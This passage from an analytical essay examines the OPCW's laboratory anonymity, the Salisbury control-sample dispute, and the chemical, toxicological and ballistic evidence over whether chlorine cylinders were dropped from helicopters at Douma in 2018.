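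Both laboratories can make the same error for reasons unrelated to custody. They follow the Secretariat's instructions on what to look for, and they may use the same reference database. If the instructions leave out a chemical, both may miss it.

### Why the laboratories stay anonymous

The OPCW publishes the list of designated laboratories and their grades, but not which of them worked on a particular case. The laboratories sign confidentiality agreements. The Secretariat gives member states its own account of the results rather than the laboratories' full reports, because a full report could reveal who wrote it.

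The main argument for keeping the laboratories anonymous is that it protects the chemists. Nearly all of them work for a state, and many for a defence ministry. If people knew which laboratory was analysing samples from an attack, its own government or the government under suspicion could press it for a convenient answer. Anonymity also protects the laboratory afterwards from states that may want to punish it for a finding they dislike. A small country might hesitate to offer its laboratory if the work could start a quarrel with a larger country.

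The drawback is that outsiders have to take the laboratories' independence on trust. On the March 2026 list, 12 of the 25 laboratories that appear to be in good standing are in NATO countries. If the Director-General drew two at random, both would be in NATO countries about 22% of the time. The choice is not random, and a suspicious government can't tell whether it was balanced. Nor can it read the chemists' data or check whether they had a conflict of interest, even though the tests put so much weight on data that another chemist could check.

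The secrecy is not quite complete. Under the 2015 guidelines, a laboratory that does satisfactory work on authentic samples can receive an automatic A in the next proficiency test, so that it does not have to do the same amount of work twice. In the March 2026 ratings, laboratories in Belgium, France and Germany have an A with a special mark for the 58th test, although none of them took that test or helped to run it. The mark probably indicates this credit, which would mean that these laboratories had analysed authentic samples.

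If so, anyone can see roughly when a laboratory has handled real samples, though not which ones. The same mark appears beside earlier grades for laboratories in China, Iran, Switzerland and the United States, among others, which would mean that the OPCW does not rely only on Western laboratories. Neither Russian laboratory has the mark, but the OPCW may still have used them, because the credit is optional and small jobs do not qualify.

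### Salisbury: a control sample becomes an accusation

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A third person also went to hospital. Britain said the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

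Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), the OPCW's own team collected the samples, so the case did not have the custody gap of Khan Shaykhun. The Secretariat used four designated laboratories, twice the minimum, and they confirmed the identity of the chemical. On 12 April, the Secretariat sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all the other member states, and released a summary to the public.

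Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from a Swiss laboratory that had analysed the samples. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March and said the samples contained BZ, an agent that incapacitates people by causing confusion and hallucinations. Lavrov said the United States, Britain and other countries could have BZ in their arsenals, while the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. If he was right, the OPCW had hidden a result that pointed away from Russia.

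The laboratory, Spiez, could not defend itself. Its spokesman, Andreas Bucher, told Russian media that its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality and that it could neither confirm nor deny anything. He added that the OPCW had refused a Russian request to name the laboratories, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018).

The OPCW answered on 18 April, at a meeting of the Executive Council that Britain had requested. Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the OPCW Laboratory had put 3Q, a precursor of BZ, into a control sample. He said it had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW Team in Salisbury". Two of the designated laboratories had reported 3Q back, as they should have, and the Secretariat had recorded this in its report. No laboratory had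 found any other chemical.

The two accounts are compatible if Lavrov had seen all or part of a genuine laboratory report and misunderstood or misrepresented it. Designated laboratories are not told which container holds the control, as Lawrence Livermore noted in *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, so an honest report from Spiez would have listed 3Q as a finding. Only the Secretariat knew that it had added the chemical to the control. Lavrov also spoke of BZ, whereas the control contained only an ingredient for making it.

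The OPCW's members had adopted the rule on disguised controls in 1997, two decades before the poisoning, so the OPCW did not invent this explanation for the case. For Russia's version to be true, the OPCW would have had to find BZ or 3Q in a real sample, conceal this from its members, and count on every laboratory that had found it to keep quiet. Russia could support its version by publishing the 27 March report in full. If the report gives results for each container, as laboratories do in the biomedical tests, readers could see whether 3Q came from the same container as the nerve agent.

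The weak point in the OPCW's defence is that other governments could not check it themselves and had to accept the word of the organisation that Russia was accusing. Üzümcü told the Council that the Secretariat had done its work without the involvement of other member states. Marc-Michael Blum, the head of the OPCW Laboratory, who had led the team in Britain, briefed the members in detail. But the OPCW withheld the laboratories' full reports to avoid identifying the laboratories, even though Russia had by then publicly pointed to a Swiss one.

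With a small change in procedure, the OPCW Laboratory could have written down the contents of each control and deposited the list under seal with a third party before the samples left. The Council could then have opened the list on 18 April and looked for 3Q, without revealing the name of any laboratory.

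## Was chlorine gas released at Douma?

Chlorine gas reacts with so many materials that it disappears within hours of a release. The FFM's inspectors reached Location 2 fourteen days after the attack and Location 4 eighteen days after it, too late to find the gas, so they looked for the compounds that chlorine leaves in wood, concrete, cloth and metal. Household bleach and some pesticides can leave some of the same compounds, and much of the dispute about the chemistry is over whether they did at Douma. The cause of death is also disputed, because military toxicologists whom the OPCW consulted reportedly thought that chlorine did not explain how the victims had died.

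### What the Fact-Finding Mission found

On contact with moisture, chlorine gas forms hydrochloric acid (HCl) and hypochlorous acid (HOCl):

Cl₂ + H₂O → HCl + HOCl

These acids add chlorine to nearby organic molecules, and some of the products are stable enough to last until inspectors arrive. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019), two designated laboratories analysed 25 of the FFM's 64 samples from Locations 2 and 4 and found chlorinated organic compounds in samples from both buildings.

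Some early reports had blamed sarin, but neither laboratory found a nerve agent or its breakdown products. The FFM also sent the laboratories blood plasma from people who said the attack had affected them, and they found none of the marks that nerve agents leave on blood proteins. The plasma could not show whether those people had breathed chlorine, because the known signs of chlorine in the body fade within days.

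The FFM became more definite about the chemical over time. The first laboratory results arrived on 22 May 2018. The original draft of the FFM's interim report, which became public as OPCW (2020), lists six possible sources of the chlorine, including chlorine gas, phosgene and the active ingredient of bleach, and adds that the actual chemical had not been identified. The interim report published that July, OPCW (2018), said only that the laboratories had found various chlorinated compounds and that the team was still working out what they meant. In the final report of March 2019, the FFM settled on "likely molecular chlorine". Its broader term, "reactive chlorine", covers bleach as well as chlorine gas.

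The inspectors narrowed the list partly by chemistry. Phosgene and cyanogen chloride, two other poison gases, break down into hydrochloric acid, which cannot add chlorine to phenol, a molecule that occurs in wood. The laboratories had found trichlorophenol, which is phenol with three added chlorine atoms, so neither gas could explain the results alone. This left chlorine gas, hypochlorous acid and bleach. The inspectors had seen no bleach stains at either building, and the lamps, pipes and drawer handles at Location 4 were corroded. They also reasoned that hypochlorous acid forms when chlorine gas reacts with water, so the gas must have been there first.

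That last step was weak, because bleach also contains some hypochlorous acid, and the FFM noted that bleach can produce trichlorophenol. In 2019 the published chemistry supported the finding of "reactive chlorine" well. The finding that it was likely chlorine gas depended more on the absence of bleach stains and on witnesses who described a yellow-green cloud and a smell like cleaning products, but much stronger.

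The published results also had two gaps. The inspectors had taken a blank near Location 2, but the FFM's results do not include an analysis of it, so readers could not tell whether ordinary concrete in Douma contained the same compounds. The IIT partly closed this gap in 2023 by citing a later study that found no reportable chlorinated phenols in the blank. The FFM also did not publish amounts for any of the chlorinated organic compounds. A redacted version of the interim report, also public as OPCW (2020), refers to "high levels" of them, while the final report refers only to "levels".

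### Could it have been bleach or pesticide?

The IIT's answer in the OPCW's 2023 report depends on how many chlorine atoms have attached to the ring of a phenol molecule, which can hold up to five. Chlorine gas and bleach both add them one at a time, but each of the first three makes the ring less reactive, so the fourth is much harder to add. The IIT therefore treats tetrachlorophenol, which has four, as a sign of concentrated chlorine gas.

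Tetrachlorophenol could also come from a pesticide. Pentachlorophenol, which has five chlorine atoms, is an old wood preservative that contains 5 to 10% tetrachlorophenol as an impurity. A surface treated with it should therefore hold roughly 9 to 19 times as much pentachlorophenol as tetrachlorophenol, and a laboratory that detected the impurity should easily detect the main ingredient. The IIT reported no pentachlorophenol in the samples from either building. It also found no known process that would remove pentachlorophenol from concrete or bedding and leave tetrachlorophenol behind. The preservative was meant for outdoor wood such as utility poles, so it would be unusual on a pillow.

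The reply on pesticide is better supported than the reply on bleach, because anyone who blames this preservative has to explain why its main ingredient was missing. The case against bleach rests on theory and a lack of published counterexamples. The IIT describes no experiment in which a laboratory soaked similar concrete, cloth or paint in bleach and tested for tetrachlorophenol. Such an experiment would be cheap, and finding no tetrachlorophenol would make the case much stronger.

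The laboratories also agreed with each other less than the IIT's summary might suggest. The table gives the main chlorine markers that each laboratory listed in the FFM's 2019 results.

| Sample | One laboratory | The other laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete from the crater's edge, Location 2 | Trichlorophenol | None listed |
| Wood under a basement water tank, Location 2 | Chlorinated acetic acids | Bornyl chloride, trichlorophenol |
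| Damp wood from under the cylinder, Location 4 | Bornyl chloride | Bornyl chloride, trichlorophenol |
| Pillow cover, Location 4 | Trichlorophenol, tetrachlorophenol | None listed |
| Paint chips from behind the bed, Location 4 | Tetrachlorophenol | Unnamed chlorinated compounds (trace) |
| Concrete dust from the hospital tunnel | Trichlorophenol, tetrachlorophenol | Unnamed chlorinated compounds (trace) |

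The bornyl chloride in the damp wood is the only finding in these samples explicitly credited to both laboratories. Neither laboratory confirmed the other's finding of tetrachlorophenol. They may have used different methods or looked for different things, since their main task was to search for banned chemicals. The IIT later asked for more of the underlying data, but it still credits the tetrachlorophenol finding at Location 4 to only one laboratory.

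At Location 2, where all the deaths attributed to the gas occurred, the only tetrachlorophenol found was in concrete that a third party collected on 8 April. The evidence for this marker is better at Location 4 because the inspectors took the pillow cover and paint samples themselves, but nobody was in that building when the cylinder arrived.

The tunnel result is hard to fit with the IIT's account. Nobody claims that a cylinder landed in the tunnel to the hospital, and the FFM wrote that it had found nothing there relevant to the attack. Yet one laboratory found tetrachlorophenol in the dust and listed no pentachlorophenol. Gas may have drifted in, since the entrance is about 50 metres from Location 2 and witnesses saw a coloured cloud close by. But the laboratories found only phenols with one or two chlorine atoms in concrete from the street outside Location 2, which the IIT takes as a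 sign that the gas had thinned out by the time it reached the street. Gas that thin should not have made tetrachlorophenol in the tunnel, unless enough of it sank and collected there.

The same dust contained three insecticides and a weedkiller, so the tetrachlorophenol may have come from an unrelated product. If an ordinary source in Douma could leave tetrachlorophenol without pentachlorophenol, the marker is weaker than the IIT claims. The IIT does not mention the tunnel in its discussion of the chemistry.

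When the FFM compared the bedroom at Location 4 with early videos, it noticed that somebody seemed to have cleaned the cylinder and that a layer of white powder was gone. There was also a viscous liquid around the room and on a pair of disposable gloves that was not apparent in the videos. One laboratory measured 17,000 parts per million of chloride in the gloves, but the FFM did not say what the liquid was.

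Syria raised a related objection. The FFM had found no leak from the cylinder and no gas in the room, but the wood under the cylinder was damp and contained more chlorinated compounds than any other wood sample. The OPCW (2019) replied in writing to Syria and Russia that the cylinder had leaked earlier and was partly empty by the visit. An earlier leak explains the chlorine, but not why the wood was still damp after 18 days.

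### Evidence from wood, copper and frost

The best chemical evidence for gas at both buildings is in the conifer wood. Conifers contain alpha-pinene, which hydrochloric acid can turn into bornyl chloride. Hypochlorous acid turns phenol into trichlorophenol. Chlorine gas produces both acids when it meets moisture, so it can leave both markers in the same piece of wood. Bleach alone should not make bornyl chloride, and hydrochloric acid alone cannot make trichlorophenol.

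One laboratory found both markers in two pieces of wood that the inspectors had collected themselves, one from the basement at Location 2 and one from the bed at Location 4. Somebody could still have produced the markers by applying acid and bleach separately. A sample of conifer wood from an unaffected building in Douma would have helped to rule out an everyday source such as cleaning products, but the published results include none.

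The laboratory then tried to estimate how much chlorine each piece of wood had been exposed to. It treated parts of the samples with concentrated chlorine gas and measured the trichlorophenol again. Wood already exposed to a lot of chlorine should have little unreacted phenol left, so its trichlorophenol should rise less. Trichlorophenol rose about 5-fold in the most exposed samples and 100-fold in the least exposed.

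If the second exposure used up all the remaining phenol, a 5-fold increase means that the original event had converted 20% of the available phenol, and a 100-fold increase means that it had converted 1%.

At Location 2, the two heavily exposed pieces came from floor level, one in the room under the crater and one in the basement. The lightly exposed pieces came from about two metres up. Chlorine gas would produce this pattern, because it is 2.5 times as dense as air and collects near the floor. Bleach poured on a floor would leave a similar pattern, although it would not easily reach the top of a kitchen door, where the inspectors took one of the pieces. The IIT writes that the FFM collected the timber from the room under the crater, but the FFM's own table appears to list it among the samples that witnesses handed over. If so, one of the two heavily exposed pieces has a weaker chain of custody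 than the IIT implies.

Chlorination also fell with distance from the cylinder. The concrete in the room under it contained tetrachlorophenol, the crater's edge had trichlorophenol, and the street had only the less chlorinated forms. The blank, from farther away, had no reportable amount of any of them. The pattern fits a source on the roof terrace, but it is weak evidence that the source was a gas, since bleach splashed around the crater would also leave the strongest traces there. The pattern also rests on few data points, and the most chlorinated sample is the third party's concrete.

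The IIT sent a forensic institute a copper wire that had hung from the ceiling in the room under the crater. The structure and composition of the wire's green coating matched those of the coating that forms on copper exposed to chlorine gas, and did not match those produced by natural corrosion or exposure to salt. The IIT does not say whether the institute also compared the wire with copper exposed to bleach.

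A video taken at Location 2 about an hour after the attack shows frost on the cylinder. The IIT checked the file's metadata. The air that evening was about 23°C, so something must have cooled the metal sharply. Liquefied gas does this as it boils off inside a cylinder. The frost does not identify the gas, but it makes it very hard to defend the theory that someone splashed a few bottles of bleach around an empty cylinder, because that would not have cooled the metal enough.

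The IIT added that faking the traces with bleach would have taken elaborate planning. The culprits would have needed solutions of several strengths for different parts of Location 2, and separate treatments with acid and bleach for the conifer wood. They could not have known which items the inspectors would take. Soaking the bedding at Location 4 would probably have washed out the chlorinated phenols, because they dissolve in strongly alkaline liquids such as bleach.

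Some of this is overstated. People staging a scene would not need to plan a pattern that only a chemist would look for, and carelessly using acid and bleach together would release some chlorine gas. The IIT replied that this would not produce enough gas to explain the results. It also wrote that no sample was inconsistent with gas from the cylinders. That may be true, but the laboratories found no chlorine markers in a scarf and a stuffed toy that witnesses had handed over from a basement.

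Even so, bleach is a poor explanation for the evidence as a whole, mainly because of the conifer wood and the frost. Syria argued in March 2019 that somebody had staged the scene with real chlorine by putting the cylinder on the bed at Location 4 and opening the valve. Gas from an opened valve would leave the same markers as gas from a cylinder that fell through the roof, so the chemistry doesn't show how the cylinders arrived.

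### How much can outsiders check?

A chemist could check much of the reasoning against published work. That work covers the reaction of chlorine with water, the production of trichlorophenol by bleach, the share of tetrachlorophenol in the old wood preservative, and the reaction that turns alpha-pinene into bornyl chloride.

The combination of markers in conifer wood is newer. The IIT's chemist said that nobody had reported it before the attack and that it became widely known through the FFM's investigation. The IIT reasonably argued from this that no one could have planned to fake it. But the most useful marker therefore had no independent track record when the OPCW first relied on it. Other chemists can test it without access to Douma by exposing separate pine samples to chlorine gas, to bleach, and to bleach and acid.

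Other steps depend on laboratory work that the OPCW has only summarised. For the second exposure of the wood, the IIT gives the range of increases but not the result for each piece, the dose of gas or the margin of error. It reports the institute's conclusion about the copper wire without the measurements. Readers also cannot see the third laboratory's data on the third party's concrete, or how much tetrachlorophenol the laboratories found.

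Some of the secrecy protects the laboratories, but the OPCW could publish the amounts and the results for the controls without naming anyone.

### Did the victims die as chlorine kills?

Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) discusses an early report that described foaming at the mouth and attributed the casualties to an organophosphate, one of the family of chemicals that includes nerve agents. The laboratories found no nerve agent, so investigators had to ask whether chlorine could have caused the same signs.

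The FFM concluded that the victims had been exposed to an inhaled irritant or poison, but it could not link their symptoms to a specific chemical. Its experts saw roughly 20 bodies in the videos from inside Location 2, many with thick white foam around the nose and mouth. The foam was heavier than the fluid that usually comes up from the lungs, and some victims had none, though others beside them did. Some had wet hair, although the room was dry. The victims did not seem to have been trying to escape or cover their faces, which suggested a very rapid collapse.

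German military toxicologists had reportedly gone further in June 2018. They told OPCW staff that the sudden collapse and rapid, heavy foaming did not fit chlorine, according to Aaron Maté, a journalist who writes for The Grayzone and a long-standing critic of the OPCW's account. Maté quotes the then head of the OPCW Laboratory as recording that the toxicologists had raised "the possibility of a staged attack".

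The final FFM report contains no such opinion. It says the team consulted five toxicologists, one of them also a doctor, and its timeline lists consultations in September and October 2018 but none in June. Maté reports that the OPCW has since confirmed part of the story in a legal dispute with Brendan Whelan, one of the two dissenting inspectors. It stated that classified information from toxicologists, which Whelan had cited in letters to the Director-General, "was not included in the Final Report".

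Maté calls this an admission of censorship. The quoted statement confirms that the OPCW left the information out, but it does not give the reason or show that the Germans were right. Leaving it out was still a serious failing. The FFM was telling governments that the chemical was probably chlorine, even though qualified experts had reportedly told it that the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning. It could have reported their view and explained why it disagreed.

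The IIT gave anonymised accounts and data from 55 people, including survivors, rescuers and medical staff, to a toxicologist who had never worked on the case. The toxicologist concluded that the accounts fitted a rapid release of a large dose of chlorine. The IIT conceded that none of the symptoms is unique to chlorine and that they might not be conclusive without the other evidence.

Some medical staff told the FFM that their patients had breathed smoke and dust from the shelling and did not look like victims of a chemical attack. Others described foaming, breathing trouble and a strong smell of chlorine. The IIT's toxicologist accepted that dust could explain some of the mild cases. Dust is unlikely to explain dozens of deaths in one building among people with no visible wounds.

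Whether chlorine could have killed so quickly depends mainly on the concentration. According to the IIT's report, fluid begins to collect in the lungs three to four hours after exposure to 25 to 50 parts per million. Above 50 parts per million the symptoms begin abruptly, and above 400 people die within minutes. The IIT estimated that the concentration at Location 2 reached at least 1,000 parts per million. An expert thinking of a typical outdoor attack or industrial leak would expect slower deaths and more people running away. Bellingcat had already suggested in 2019 that an unusually severe exposure might explain the symptoms.

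A rough calculation shows that one cylinder could hold enough gas to kill. A 100-litre cylinder normally takes about 125 kg of liquid chlorine, which becomes about 43 cubic metres of gas at 23°C. Suppose the building contained 2,000 cubic metres of air and 95% of the gas escaped outdoors. The remaining 2.1 cubic metres, evenly mixed, would still give an average of about 1,070 parts per million. The building's volume and the share that escaped are assumptions, but the cylinder would hold too little to kill only if they were badly wrong.

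The IIT also obtained two independently developed computer models of how gas would spread from the cylinder through the building. The modellers varied the weather, the angle of the cylinder, and which doors and windows were open. In the simulations, the gas cut off escape from the third floor after about 20 seconds, and reached a deadly concentration on the second floor within 60 seconds and on every floor within three minutes. It thinned out over the next hour, which fits the accounts of rescuers who entered later and survived.

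The models help to explain where people died. Residents sheltering in the basement from the bombardment had learned to go upstairs in a chemical attack, because chlorine sinks. At Location 2 the gas was coming from the roof, so anyone who went upstairs moved towards it. The IIT thought this was probably why most of the dead lay on the stairs and on the first and second floors.

But both models start from the assumption that a cylinder emptied into the building, so they show that such a release could have killed people there, not that it happened. The IIT has not published the inputs, and its description of them is unclear. In one paragraph it mentions varying how full the cylinder was and how quickly the gas spread, but in the next it says that every simulation released the same amount at the same rate.

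Maté objects that the IIT asked its toxicologist only about a selection of witness accounts, and that the toxicologist never addressed the foam in the videos or the Germans' opinion. The first objection goes too far, because the IIT writes that the toxicologist also reviewed videos and photographs. But the conclusion the IIT attributes to the toxicologist concerns the accounts, and the IIT's section on symptoms doesn't discuss the German assessment. The IIT gives its own explanation for the foam, which is that chlorine forms acids in the body's moist tissues and this can lead to foamy secretions. It also cites a post-mortem description of frothy fluid in the airways of somebody who died after breathing chlorine.

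So foam is compatible with chlorine, but the IIT does not show that so much of it could form in people who collapsed within a minute or two. It also does not explain how chlorine would cause the narrowed pupils it lists among the signs. Its specialists attributed the victims' clouded eyes to chlorine burns, whereas the FFM had warned that eyes can cloud simply with time after death.

The positions of the bodies are also less informative than both sides have assumed. The FFM dated the videos from inside the building to between 13 and 16 hours after the attack. Rescuers had first entered soon after 21:00 the previous evening, and many of the dead in one video seem to have been moved into a single room, so a pile of bodies in the middle of a room is poor evidence of where those people collapsed or how quickly.

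The IIT considered whether the victims had died elsewhere and been moved to Location 2. It saw no wounds from blows, bullets or shrapnel in the images. The bodies were fully stiff when rescuers carried them out, from which the IIT inferred that the victims had died about 9 to 16 hours earlier. If the rescuers began at about 9:00, as witnesses told the FFM, the victims died between 17:00 and midnight on 7 April. This fits the time of the attack and makes it unlikely that the bodies were collected over several days. The timing does not rule out that the victims died nearby that evening and were then moved.

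Examining the bodies might have answered several of these questions, but the dead had already been buried when the inspectors entered Douma. On 26 April 2018 the OPCW asked Syria for help in exhuming them. Syria replied on 4 May with a list of conditions, and the OPCW dropped the idea because of the time that had passed, according to its 2019 answers. No OPCW investigator examined any of the 43 dead or tested their hair, where the FFM had said traces of chlorine might last.

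## Did the Douma cylinders fall from a helicopter?

The chlorine traces could not show how the cylinders had arrived, so investigators relied on dents, holes and rubble. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, concluded that somebody had probably placed both cylinders by hand. Three outside experts consulted by the FFM, and two more who advised the IIT, concluded that the cylinders had fallen from above.

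### The two scenes

At Location 2, the cylinder lay on a roof terrace with its front end in a hole in the concrete floor. According to the OPCW's 2023 report, the hole measured 66 by 50 cm and the cylinder was 35 cm across, but it had not fallen through. Its valve had broken off, and a mangled metal frame with fins lay beside it. The FFM's inspectors also saw damage to the wall and roof above the terrace, and a similar hole in the roof of a nearby building.

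At Location 4, the cylinder lay on a bed on the top floor. The hole in the ceiling, which measured 166 by 105 cm, was near the opposite corner of the room. One side of the cylinder was flattened, but its valve was still attached. The bedroom floor had no visible hole, the side of the wardrobe was unmarked, and a water tank right beside the hole on the roof looked undamaged. If the cylinder fell, it broke through a concrete roof, crossed the room and landed on the bed, despite weighing up to 300 kg.

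The inspectors knew they needed help to explain this. In the original draft of the OPCW's interim report, they asked for studies by specialists in metallurgy and structural engineering or mechanics. Al-Bab's *Syria conflict unanswered questions about Douma chemical attack* (2018) noted that the version published in July 2018 promised such a study of the bedroom cylinder.

### Henderson's argument for manual placement

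Henderson had gone to Douma to support the FFM. His assessment, which Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* describes as 15 pages long, is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the FFM released its final report. The assessment appeared online that May, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020).

He compared the hypothesis that the cylinders fell from an aircraft at an "unknown altitude" with the hypothesis that somebody placed them by hand. He ran computer simulations of a cylinder hitting a concrete roof and compared the results with the damage at each site. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) points out that, despite that wording, he simulated only drops from 500 m or higher.

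His answer for Location 2 depended largely on this minimum height. Without air resistance, an object that falls 500 m lands at about 99 metres per second (m/s), or more than 350 km/h. Henderson calculated that a cylinder falling from that height would have gone through the terrace. He found that a much slower impact matched the scene, and he counted the difference in speed as evidence against a fall. He also considered whether the cylinder had lost speed by hitting the corner of the wall first. He rejected this because he saw too little damage on the rest of the cylinder, and because he thought such a collision would not have led to the hole in the terrace.

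He thought the hole looked more like one made by a mortar or rocket. He cited the shape of the bent reinforcing bars, marks that could have come from fragments, scorching on the ceiling below and the similar hole nearby. On this account, somebody put the cylinder in a hole left by earlier shelling.

His objections at Location 4 were mainly about geometry. He could find no way for the cylinder to have passed through the hole with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were, or to have then bounced onto the bed. He concluded there was a "higher probability" that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand.

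### What the FFM's experts calculated

The FFM turned to experts from three countries in late 2018. In its written answers to Syria and Russia, the OPCW said the experts had received all the photographs, videos and measurements from the scenes and used different methods. They worked backwards from the damage to the speeds and angles that could have caused it, so the OPCW told Russia that the calculations did not assume any particular height, or even an aircraft.

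This was a better method than starting from a minimum height, but the OPCW's answer was incomplete. A graph in its 2019 report of the cylinder's remaining speed after it hit the roof at Location 4 has the label "H150", which Russia read as a drop from 150 m. The IIT later reviewed the three studies and reported that they did contain height estimates, which the FFM had left out of its text.

The OPCW also said it had not discussed aircraft or manual placement because the FFM's mandate did not cover them. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, a paper by critics of the OPCW, calls this reasoning fallacious. The critics have a point, because the FFM could not judge whether the cylinders were weapons without asking how they got there.

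The OPCW has not published the three studies, so outsiders cannot compare the experts' assumptions. The table shows what the IIT disclosed about the studies' results, alongside the results of its own experts.

| | FFM's experts | IIT's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Location 2: impact speed | 55 m/s (one study) | 55 m/s |
| Location 2: angle | 45° nose-down (one study) | 45° nose-down |
| Location 2: drop height | No agreement | At least 175 m |
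| Location 4: impact speed | 50–60 m/s | 50–60 m/s, or at least 72 m/s for stronger concrete |
| Location 4: angle | Close to horizontal | Within 20° of horizontal |
| Location 4: minimum drop height | 100–166 m | About 140 m |

The three FFM experts agreed that the cylinder had made the hole at Location 2. They disagreed about the height it fell from because they differed on whether it hit the wall first. The figures of 55 m/s and 45° apply only if it hit the terrace directly. The IIT's ballistics expert reached the same two figures, but had read the earlier studies, so the match is not fully independent confirmation.

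One of the heights, 100 m, is puzzling because an object that falls that far from rest can reach at most 44 m/s, less than the 50 to 60 m/s the experts reportedly agreed on for Location 4. Perhaps one of them assumed a weaker roof, or a helicopter that was already descending. The published summary does not explain the discrepancy.

The strength of the concrete matters a great deal, and the OPCW has not disclosed what strength any of the FFM's experts assumed. When the IIT's expert repeated the simulation for Location 4 with stronger concrete, the cylinder needed at least 72 m/s to break through. Ignoring air resistance, a cylinder would reach 50 to 60 m/s after falling about 130 to 180 m, and 72 m/s after about 260 m.

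### How one helicopter could leave two such different scenes

The IIT consulted two experts who had not worked on Douma before. One studied the impacts and estimated how fast and at what angle each cylinder had hit. The other simulated almost 80,000 falls to find out which kinds of drop would produce those speeds and angles.

Over a fall this short, the speed at impact depends mostly on height. In the simulations, a cylinder that fell 175 m hit at about 55 m/s, only slightly slower than it would have without air resistance. The angle at impact is harder to explain. The frame gave the cylinder a heavy nose and three tail fins, which should make it land nose-first, like a dart. That fits Location 2, but the cylinder at Location 4 landed flat.

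The IIT thinks the crew pushed the cylinder out of the back of the helicopter tail-first, so that the tail dropped over the edge and the nose pointed at the sky. Like a dart released pointing the wrong way, a cylinder dropped like this swings back and forth before it settles. In one simulated fall from 175 m, it nearly tumbles after about two seconds, and then the air pushes its nose down. The nose swings too far, the cylinder briefly flies upside down, and it is swinging back when it hits the roof horizontally. The fall takes about six seconds, which is too short for the swinging to die out. After a much longer fall, the cylinder would have steadied and landed nose-first.

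A small change in a cylinder's starting angle can change how it lands. In simulations with the helicopter moving at 10 m/s, a cylinder that started at 101° landed flat, while one that started at 105° landed nose-first. A single helicopter could therefore have dropped both cylinders from the same height and at the same speed, with only a slight difference in how the crew pushed them.

This explanation is ingenious and the physics is sound, but the number of simulations makes it seem better tested than it is. The expert ran one model almost 80,000 times with different settings, and the IIT does not report how many runs ended in a flat landing. Because a change of four degrees can turn one scene into the other, the model can fit a wide range of damage. It also leaves out wind and sideways motion, and relies on estimates of the cylinders' shape and weight. The IIT reasonably argues that these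 simplifications barely affect the link between height and speed, but the landing angle is much more sensitive, and nobody can now recover the details that determined it.

The IIT also commissioned drop trials from specialised outside institutions, which it does not name. They built replicas of the cylinder, its frame and the concrete roof, and dropped the replica cylinder from 16 m. They chose this height because somebody might have pushed the cylinder off a building beside Location 4 that is 14.1 to 15.6 m higher than the damaged roof. Location 2 has no higher building next to it. When the replica landed flat, it did not break through the roof. This is expected, because an object that falls 16 m lands at about 18 m/s, with roughly an eighth of the energy it would have at 50 m/s.

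The trials are good evidence against a drop from the neighbouring building, and their results agreed with the computer model at low speed. But the IIT reports no trial at the speeds its account depends on. A much stronger test would be to drop a replica cylinder so that it hits a replica roof at 50 to 60 m/s, and see whether it breaks through, keeps its valve and ends up on the other side of a room.

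### Other ways to get the cylinders there

Jaysh al-Islam, which held the town, owned at least one "hell cannon", an improvised mortar that can fire projectiles of up to 800 kg. The IIT ruled out the cannon as the launcher because a projectile has to fit tightly in the barrel, and the cylinders had fixed fins that stuck out far beyond their sides. The IIT also found no sign of a rocket motor at either building.

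Russia argued that a 120 mm mortar or artillery shell had made the hole at Location 2. The FFM replied that the terrace lacked the fragment damage that an explosion would cause. The IIT added that the lower parts of the walls had no visible fragment marks, and that the marks higher up did not fit an explosion at the hole. A witness told the FFM that somebody had lit a fire in the room below after the attack to get rid of the chemical, which would explain the scorching. Russia also pointed to traces of the explosive TNT in samples from Location 4. The laboratories had found TNT in 20 samples from several sites, which is unsurprising in a heavily bombarded town, so the traces are weak evidence of what made that particular hole.

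A panel of critics complained in the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) that the FFM had too quickly dismissed an explosion as the cause of the hole, although the next roof had an almost identical one. The panel understood that a mortar had made the second hole. The complaint is fair, because the FFM photographed that hole but did not explain it, and the IIT does not discuss it in its assessment of the impacts. If a mortar did make it, Henderson's idea of an existing hole becomes more plausible, although his idea still would not explain the dents in the cylinder.

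The IIT considered manual placement highly unlikely. It estimated that a full cylinder in its frame weighed about 297 kg. Each was 167.5 cm long and 75 cm wide across the fins. People would have had to carry two of these up several flights of stairs during heavy shelling and, at Location 2, get one through a narrow door or a small window. This account slightly overstates the difficulty, because they could have carried the frame separately. Most residents were also sheltering in basements, so fewer people would have seen the cylinders being moved.

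The damage is a bigger problem for manual placement. Henderson himself thought that the cylinder at Location 4 had hit a horizontal surface while lying flat. If it did not hit that roof, it must have hit something else just as hard before someone put it in the bedroom. A photograph from 9 April 2018, two days after the attack, shows the cylinder without the rust that Henderson noted when he doubted that anyone would load such an old, damaged cylinder onto an aircraft. The IIT attributes the later corrosion to leaking chlorine.

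The IIT obtained flight observations that show no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04. Between 19:10 and 19:40, when witnesses placed the attack, observers saw at least five Mi-8 or Mi-17 transport helicopters circling over the town. Five had taken off from Dumayr airbase, about 32 km away, at times that fit these sightings. The IIT does not name the observers, and the observations it describes do not include the helicopters' height.

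### Where Henderson and the IIT really differ

At Location 2, the main difference is Henderson's assumption that the cylinder would have been dropped from at least 500 m. The IIT's experts said his results supported at most the conclusion that the cylinder, if it fell, fell from less than 500 m. They are right, because he had found an impact that matched the scene and set it aside on the grounds that a helicopter would not fly that low. That is a judgement about tactics rather than engineering, and according to the IIT, he gave no justification for the 500 m figure. The figure matters because a cylinder dropped from 500 m has almost three times as much energy as one dropped from 175 m.

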